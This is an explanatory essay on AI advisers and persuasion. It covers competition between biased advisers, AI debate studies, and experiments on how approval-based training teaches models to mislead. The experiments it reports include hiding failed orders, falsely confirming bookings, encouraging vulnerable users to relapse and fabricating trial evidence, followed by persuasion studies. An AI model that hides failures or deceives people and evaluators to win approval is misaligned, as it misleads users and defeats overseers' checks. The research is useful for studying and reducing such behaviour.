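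**A user with noisy choice** honestly reports her estimate of each action's value in every round. At the end she chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated value), so a larger λ means fewer mistakes. The noise lowers her expected payoff by at most ln(number of actions) / λ, or about 0.035 with two drugs and λ = 20. But it also means an aligned adviser would only need to get her estimates approximately right, because small changes in her beliefs only slightly change her choice probabilities. This version also assumes that her information and the advisers' are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

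She can also lose out if the conversation ends before her estimates settle. For two drugs, the theorem guarantees that the error in her estimates will fall to 0.1 only after more than six trillion rounds of conversation. Estimates may settle much faster in real conversations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a doctor's will settle within a ten-minute consultation.

**A user who picks one adviser after a trial** measures how well she does with each and then consults only the best. She gets at least what an aligned adviser would give her minus 2ε, without any assumption about how much an aligned adviser could teach her. Any company that switched to the aligned rule would win her custom, and she would then hear only its adviser, so the argument holds whichever company switches. In the model, companies care only about what she does, whether or not she chose their adviser. A fee for being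 chosen would strengthen the result, since a rejected company would have more to gain by offering better advice. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues had found that this kind of competition can force full disclosure (*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, 2020), but they assumed that any sender might be perfectly aligned.

All three versions have a single user, or many with identical goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to users with different goals, provided that companies can give each user a different rule. If everyone gets the same rule, competition can fail completely. In the paper's counterexample, two users need the same information. One company would like the first user to have it, but cares more about keeping the second user from acting on it. The other company has the same preferences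 with the users swapped. Both companies therefore reveal nothing, although each user has a company that would like to inform her.

### Testing the condition

To see whether real models' judgements might meet the condition, Collina and colleagues looked for the weighted mix of advisers that best matched a given user:

| Material | The user | The advisers | Error of the best mix, compared with the best single adviser |
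|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ethical scenarios | GPT-4.1 mini, told to judge by common sense | the same model with 100 rewordings of that instruction | about 52% lower |
| Film ratings | the average human rating | a model with 100 versions of an "average viewer" instruction | 71–75% lower |
| US opinion polls | 50 respondents from each survey panel | 9 language models | consistently lower |

Simple averaging did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. But the users in the theorems don't need to know the right weights, because the weights appear only in the proof. More varied advisers, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the ethical scenarios, gave similar results.

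They also computed equilibria for the version with a trial, using small tables of payoffs and up to six advisers. The user never got less than the guarantee and often got more, and adding a second adviser usually helped a lot. One table used real film ratings, but the choice of film made little difference to the user there, since their ratings of the films on offer in any one genre differed by at most 0.13.

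These experiments suggest that a mix of models can approximate a person's judgements, but they don't show whether the commercial interests of actual companies balance out, which is the main practical question. The advisers in the matching tests were models stating opinions, with no commercial incentive to sell anything. Those tests also measured average squared error, which can be small even when a few errors are large, whereas the theorems require a bound on the largest error for any action and state. The equilibrium simulations involved no conversations or human users.

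### Biases that advisers share

Biases might cancel because developers may all aim at the user's goals but miss in different directions. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many independent attempts would be enough. With two drugs and two types of patient, it gives 254 advisers for a 95% chance of bringing ε down to 0.1. There are far fewer leading developers than that, and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

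*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. If errors in advisers' goals had a correlation of 0.78, averaging any number of advisers could remove at most 22% of the variance. But correlated forecasting errors are weaker evidence of correlated goals than they look. Two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, simply because they face the same outcomes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how alike models seem depends on what we would expect from independent ones, and on which models and questions we compare. Forecasting errors are also mistakes about facts, which make even an aligned adviser less useful but don't give advisers a common bias in their goals.

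Shared commercial motives seem more serious. Rival bookshops disagree about where the reader should buy a book but agree that she should buy one. If both want her to spend $12 more than is best for her, every weighted average of their utilities has the same bias. A budgeting app that wanted her to spend $12 too little would help her more than a third bookshop. With the squared losses from the cheap-talk model, where d is how far her spending is from the best amount and b is the size of the bias,

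½(d − b)² + ½(d + b)² = d² + b²

The average differs from the user's own loss only by a constant, which the condition allows. So competition between sellers can protect her from advice that favours one brand, but not from a bias that all sellers share, such as wanting her to spend more or keep chatting.

Collusion is another risk, since an equilibrium only rules out gains from one company changing its rule alone. In the drug example, an agreement to maximise joint payoffs would be harmless, because the advisers' combined payoff is highest when every patient gets the right drug. But if B earned its maker far more per prescription than A earned A's maker, the two companies could both profit by steering everyone to B and sharing the proceeds. Even then, the theorem's condition could still hold, with a smaller weight on the B adviser.

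Users with several advisers also have to combine the advice they get. An abstract in Caltech's *Linde Institute/Social and Information Sciences Laboratory (SISL) Seminar* describes an experiment in which competing senders provided nearly enough information for full revelation. When neither sender was clearly trustworthy, receivers had to combine messages about different questions, but they tended to treat each question separately. Choosing one adviser after a trial avoids having to combine advice, but the company has to keep the adviser's behaviour the same afterwards, and the user has to be able to judge the trial's results. A doctor, for example, may see whether a patient recovers without learning whether a different drug would have worked better.

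Finally, companies may be unable to find an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Safwan Hossain and colleagues, who proved that with several independent senders, even computing one sender's best response is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general. However, the proofs for the rational user and the trial don't require a full equilibrium. They require only that no company would gain by switching to the rule an aligned adviser would follow, so the user can be protected even if the companies haven't found their best strategies. In the drug example, the switch means telling the truth. The companies still have to notice when switching would benefit them, and their strategies have to stop changing.

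### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more deliberate use of opposed advisers in 2018. In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The designer rewards only the winner, so the debaters' interests are completely opposed. Irving and colleagues hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The advisers studied by Collina and colleagues instead try to influence what the user does, and may share some goals with her and with each other. A user consulting commercial advisers can't set their incentives as a debate's designer can, so she has to hope that their sponsors' interests conflict in the right way.

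*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people in all. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Judging from the percentages, the two groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about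 COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 1.3 after a session with one adviser.

The evidence is mixed on whether a busy user could rely on her own AI agent to judge the debate for her. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges without assigning them any prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels of identical models didn't solve the problem. When the judges on a panel discussed a debate, those in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they abandoned correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

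## How training can teach an agent to mislead

The biased advisers so far misled people because a shop or a sponsor gained from it. An agent can also learn to mislead when nobody wants it to, if its training rewards it for how people respond. The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards the agent for a person's response, such as a thumbs-up or a purchase.
2. That response depends on what the person believes about the agent's work.
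3. Her beliefs are sometimes easier to change than the facts.
4. Nothing offsets the gain from misleading her.

If all four are true, training will reinforce misleading behaviour whenever the agent happens to try it. The agent doesn't need to plan to mislead, because training makes any rewarded behaviour more likely.

### Approval without success

Suppose our reader has an assistant that orders out-of-print books from dealers, and its developer trains it on her ratings. She gives a thumbs-up unless she sees that an order failed. One version of the assistant reports every failure. Another gives up on difficult dealers sooner and hides four in five of its failures, for instance by telling her the book is on its way.

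| Out of 100 orders | Honest version | Hiding version |
|---|---|---|
| Books obtained | 60 | 50 |
| Failures the reader sees | 40 | 10 |
| Failures hidden from her | 0 | 40 |
| Thumbs-up | 60 | 90 |

Training on her ratings favours the hiding version by 30 points, although it gets her ten fewer books. In general, an assistant that succeeds at a rate s and hides a share h of its failures earns

approval = s + h(1 − s)

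An agent that hides failures and has a success rate of 50% scores higher than the honest version once it hides more than one failure in five. Agents have more to gain from hiding failures on hard tasks. If the honest version obtained 95% of the books, hiding failures could add at most 5 points.

The fourth premise fails if she finds out often enough. Let q be the share of hidden failures that she discovers in time to affect the rating, and suppose each discovery costs the assistant that thumbs-up plus a further penalty worth c thumbs-up. The hiding version then earns

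0.90 − 0.40 × q × (1 + c)

which is less than 0.60 when q(1 + c) exceeds 0.75. Without a further penalty, she has to discover more than three in four hidden failures. If each discovery costs two more thumbs-up, one in four is the break-even point.

Developers do train on such ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as admitting that its changes weakened its primary reward signal's influence. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

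If a machine can check the work, for example by running a program against tests, the reward need not depend on anyone's beliefs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment that rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. The ordinary training reward raised approval much more, but it also led people to approve a larger share of the wrong answers. The model could therefore gain approval more easily by being convincing than by being right, at least on those tasks.

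### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The ordinary method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the agent's attempts, the developer fits a score to their choices, and training then maximises the score. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this method does when evaluators see only part of each attempt. The fitted score then measures how good an attempt looks to them. Averaged over an agent's attempts,

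apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

where overestimation is the average amount by which attempts look better than they are, counting the others as zero, and underestimation is the reverse. The hiding version's 0.90 is a true 0.50 plus 0.40 of overestimation.

Suppose the agent that looks best differs from the agent with the highest true value. The agent that looks best then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other, so by the equation it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this on the assumption that what happened fully determines what evaluators see. They call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the decrease in underestimation "overjustification", because the agent gives up some true value to avoid looking worse than it is.

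Lang and colleagues give examples of software installations in which the evaluator reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, and training teaches it to do so if the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log that doesn't mention a package. But if a successful installation normally leaves no message, an evaluator who distrusts silence teaches the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who uses the whole weekly meeting to prove that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

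The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons correctly. A reader who knew that the agent hid failures would infer a 50 in 90 chance of success from a report that mentions no failure. Over all 100 orders, her estimates would average 0.50, the true rate, and training would favour the honest version. Real evaluators rarely know the policy, which also changes during training.

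A developer could instead build the evaluators' limited view into the training. This led to the best policy in three of four small tests, while the standard method never did. But this approach requires knowing what evaluators believe when they see each possible log, and even then their choices may not reveal everything they want.

### Withholding things from a user whose goals the agent shares

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a case with no conflict of interest. In an assistance game, a person and an agent have the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the agent has to learn her preferences while it helps her. The agent interferes with her observations if it gives her less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why a perfectly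 aligned agent might do this.

An agent may hide some information in order to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the agent knows which ones will work on her computer. If it can't send her a message, it does best to delete the incompatible versions from the list. A user who knows that the agent does this can then infer that the remaining versions will work, something she couldn't have learned from the full list. The agent no longer has this reason to delete anything if it can tell her directly.

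The agent may also mislead a user to find out what she wants. In another example, a user chooses between two computers, and the agent will later have to choose one for her. She cares a great deal about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, but neither of today's two is. If the agent makes one of them look as if it is, it can learn her preference from her choice. This would count as deception under the behavioural definition given earlier, because she chose on the basis of a false description, even though the deception serves her own goals. The agent has no need to do this if she can tell it her preferences.

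Finally, less information can prevent mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary tells the user which setting is better, and a full manual also tells her by how much. In the model, she makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she compares 1 with 0 half the time, often chooses wrongly in those cases, and earns 3.86 on average.

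Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. The user could see one feature of every product, and the agent could see a second feature of some of them. When the agent knew nothing that the user didn't, every product it hid made the result worse. Hiding products became more useful as the agent knew more. When the user chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect choosing for the user.

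Withholding information is weak evidence of bad goals, and a developer who punished every omission would also lose useful summaries. An omission is more suspicious when the user would have wanted the information and the agent could easily have provided it, as when an agent doesn't tell a user that her order failed.

### When the agent can change what the user wants

Earlier, a charming conversation changed how much the reader valued a sponsored book, and so removed her conflict with the shop. Training can reward this as well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100:

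−100 + 100 + 100 + …

The total is zero after two showings and positive from the third onwards. If training maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each showing, the system will convert him, even though he didn't want to be converted beforehand.

The obvious response is to judge the system by some other set of Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people may object to or is too cautious to be useful. Five of them are:

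| Preferences that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | Any change counts as a success if the person endorses it afterwards |
| Those the person started with | The system may prevent the person from changing their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
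| All of them, so that the system acts only if every version of the person is at least as well off as without it | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

Using someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original preferences would keep him writing.

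Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem either. A system that considers only Bob's next rating has no reason to convert him, but it does have a reason to show clickbait, which gets a good rating now and reduces trust later. Looking further ahead removes that reason but gives the system one to convert Bob.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

In an early experiment, this kind of training produced outright lies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. They then repeatedly trained the assistant on the conversations with very good or very bad ratings.

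In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it badly when it mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to it as they would to a therapist about temptations such as drug use, and some rated it well for encouraging them to give in. When only 2% of users did so, the assistant learned to identify them from hints about their character and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

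Attempts to prevent this partly backfired. The researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to make the therapy conversations less harmful, though it improved the assistant's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Even without the safety examples, those tests often failed to detect the harmful training.

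Williams and colleagues built the premises of the argument into the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users reward such behaviour. It does show that even a simple training method can produce the behaviour within a few rounds in a model that rarely misbehaved at first.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model on the preferred version and, in one method, also on the audience's comments. With that method, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained selves. Another language model checked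 how often the messages contained each kind of misconduct:

| Task and misconduct | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

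Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in misrepresentation that El and Zou report for Llama is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Populist rhetoric is also a doubtful measure of whether a model misleads, since a populist statement can be accurate.

Success with the audience and misconduct were only weakly related. In sales, Qwen's success barely rose, but it misrepresented products more often. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, Qwen's success rose much more and its misrepresentation hardly changed. With this second audience, election disinformation stayed the same on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

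El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to its result with the simulated audience. Unlike the simulated customers, real ones can return a product that doesn't match its description.

### Training a prosecutor

False claims are easier to count when we know everything the agent was given. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 1,221 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small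 bonus for correct formatting. The instructions included "Be honest about what you present."

Training increased the average change in a stubborn juror, who started at 0.10, from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also fabricated more when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

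Across 8,800 games, after allowing for differences between cases and prompts, fabrication and misrepresentation were among the methods most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief. So were some methods that the researchers counted as acceptable, such as logical argument. The reward didn't depend on which kind the prosecutor used. Only the prosecutor was trained, so the juror didn't learn to tell them apart. A juror who expected six fabrications per game would presumably have discounted what the prosecutor said.

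Some of the fabrications were probably mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, versions from later in training accepted more of them as genuine evidence. They also accepted more when asked during the trial than when asked separately.

Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it but barely changed how they argued. Instructions about acceptable methods and training on honest examples helped at first, but the benefit shrank once the models trained for persuasion alone. The best remedy combined the instructions and honest examples with a penalty. Each kind of misconduct in a game reduced the reward by 0.3, so three kinds would cancel the largest gain possible with the stubborn juror.

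After this training, the 4-billion-parameter model used 72% fewer kinds of misconduct per game, and the 8-billion-parameter model used 61% fewer. Both also improved less at persuasion than they did when trained for persuasion alone. The change in the juror's belief grew by 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger, compared with about 75% and more than 100% after persuasion-only training.

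The penalty was less effective against false claims than against pressure, such as telling the juror what to believe. One reason may be that it counted each kind of misconduct only once per game, so a prosecutor who had invented one fact could invent five more without a further penalty. The model that assigned the penalties also measured the improvement, so part of the measured drop in misconduct could be misconduct that it no longer detected. Wei and colleagues add that simulated jurors may not respond as people do, and that larger models may behave differently.

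### Reputation, honesty training and unused skill

A company whose assistant misleads people can lose customers, which gives it a reason to change the training. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Reputation works well against behaviour that many users notice, as they did here, but less well against an assistant that misleads 2% of its users, because nearly everyone else can truthfully recommend it. Long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect target. In the case of the hidden book orders, satisfaction would fall once the reader noticed that nothing had arrived, but Bob the conspiracy theorist would stay satisfied however long it was measured.

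Training for honesty directly targets the fourth premise by penalising misleading behaviour. The experiments suggest that the effect of earlier honesty training, or of an instruction to be honest, can wear off when later training rewards only approval. A penalty during that later training holds up better, but it covers only what the judge detects. In the book example, if the judge catches half of the hidden failures, honesty earns more reward when the penalty for each one caught is more than half a thumbs-up, on top of the lost approval. The assistant would still gain by finding ways to hide failures that the judge misses, much as the booking assistant did when it switched from lying to discouragement. These experiments used small models and simulated people, so they don't establish that leading models, which have more elaborate training, fail in the same way.

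A model may also have a strategic skill that it doesn't use unprompted, like the models in the cheap-talk benchmark that named vague intervals only after a hint. These models are good evidence against inferring what an agent will do from what it can do. They are weaker evidence against the argument that training can teach an agent to mislead, because nobody had trained them on a receiver's responses. The prosecutor invented about one claim per game before its training and more afterwards, although nobody taught it to. A developer who tests a model's honesty and then trains it further on users' approval therefore has to test it again. The new tests need to use conversations like those in the training, because general benchmarks missed much of what the therapy assistant had learned.

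## How strongly AI persuades people in experiments

Training made the Old Bailey prosecutor very good at persuading a simulated juror, but real people are harder to persuade. In the largest experiments, a conversation with a model arguing for a political position raised people's agreement with that position by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and rate it again. The difference between the two ratings isn't a good measure by itself, because people also change their answers when nobody tries to persuade them. Researchers therefore assign some participants at random to a control group, which has no conversation or chats about something unrelated. Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control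 group at 47. Then

effect = 58 − 47 = 11 percentage points

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so the conversation is the likely cause of the difference. The first rating makes the estimate more precise because people's final ratings depend heavily on it.

An average effect of 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11 or that one person in five moved by 55. We also can't infer from it what anyone will do. A shift from 48 to 52 moves someone from opposing a policy to supporting it, while a larger shift from 10 to 30 leaves them opposed. Participants can also claim to agree just to please the researchers, so some experiments add a choice that requires giving something up, such as donating money. Someone who changes their mind or donates today may be back to their old opinion in a month. Attitudes, choices and lasting change are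 therefore separate outcomes, and a persuader can do well on one and badly on another.

### Training and instructions mattered more than size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average.

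| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 pp |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 pp |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 pp |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
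| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 pp |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference between them came from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. OpenAI didn't disclose what it had changed. The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. People without access to the largest models could use this method to build a fairly strong persuader. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

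The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than this basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal experience.

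Personalisation had a small effect. The models received at most the participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and political party. A personal agent that can read its owner's email has far more information about that person, so the result may not apply to such agents.

Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

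### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers counted and checked the claims in these conversations with help from a language model and professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. With the instruction to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

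Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of the factors they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. In such conversations the models made about 22 claims, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate. In an average conversation they made about six claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

The inaccuracies don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).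 The inaccuracies may arise because a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs short of true ones.

### Voters and candidates

Conversations with AI models can change people's preferences between political candidates, which might be harder to shift than their views on a policy they have rarely thought about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran the experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video adverts typically do. In the United States, they moved some voters towards whichever of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris they liked less.

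The comparison with adverts is between one exposure to a chatbot and one exposure to an advert. A campaign can show an advert to millions of people who never agreed to a political discussion, so chatbots' larger effect per person doesn't mean they would win more votes.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so these effects didn't depend on hiding its purpose. Nature Asia also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that such persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when models are instructed to be truthful, because the models' knowledge varies by subject.

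### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to rely on information.

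| Human persuaders | Background | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 selected laypeople | roughly the top tenth in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

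The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, with a further bonus for each conversation. But no individual debater or layperson had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

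The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more claims per conversation. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement of about one point could be due to chance.

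The AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters disappeared when researchers slowed its replies and shortened them. Normally it answered almost instantly, in messages averaging 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were the best-prepared humans. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

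An operator has no commercial reason to slow its agent down like this, so the unconstrained result is more relevant to text chats. But the experiment somewhat disadvantaged the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A real sales team can keep a file of ready-made answers.

### Does the number of claims explain it?

The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the remaining difference between AI and humans was small and could be due to chance. Participants' ratings were consistent with this. The constraint lowered their ratings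 of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only about half as much.

This evidence is mostly correlational, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The researchers did randomly assign the limit on length and speed, so something about that limit reduces persuasion. But besides allowing more claims, a long, instant message has more room for explanation and gives the reader less time to think of objections. Being persuaded could also lead to more claims, if people who are warming to an argument ask more questions.

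Two further findings support the claims explanation. The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to use facts, which the researchers randomly assigned, increased both the number of claims and persuasion, although it may also have changed the model's tone. A cleaner test would compare messages of the same length that contain different numbers of claims.

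Even if more claims do cause more persuasion, it isn't clear why. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, though that number would be a poor guide when the persuader argues for only one side, as all of these persuaders did.

Participants didn't seem good at spotting errors. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

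### Donations to charity

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The model had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was 14.7 pence larger, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

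This result is better evidence of influence on behaviour than any rating scale, because the money was real. But a model might not do as well when asking for a monthly payment from someone's salary. Participants had only just received the £1, and canvassers may be less persuasive when typing.

### What is left after a month, and after ten

In September 2026 the researchers contacted all participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the proposals a second time, five to ten months after their conversations.

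| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

The AI still had a small but detectable effect, while the humans no longer had a detectable one. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they gave.

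In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third remained after more than a month. A later study found that about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. These figures come from different models and topics, so they don't track one effect over time, but they suggest that most of the loss happens early.

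An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants being polite to the researchers. But someone using an agent to win a vote or make a sale may not need a lasting effect if the conversation happens just before the decision. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects add up over repeated conversations, which is how people normally use assistants.

### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

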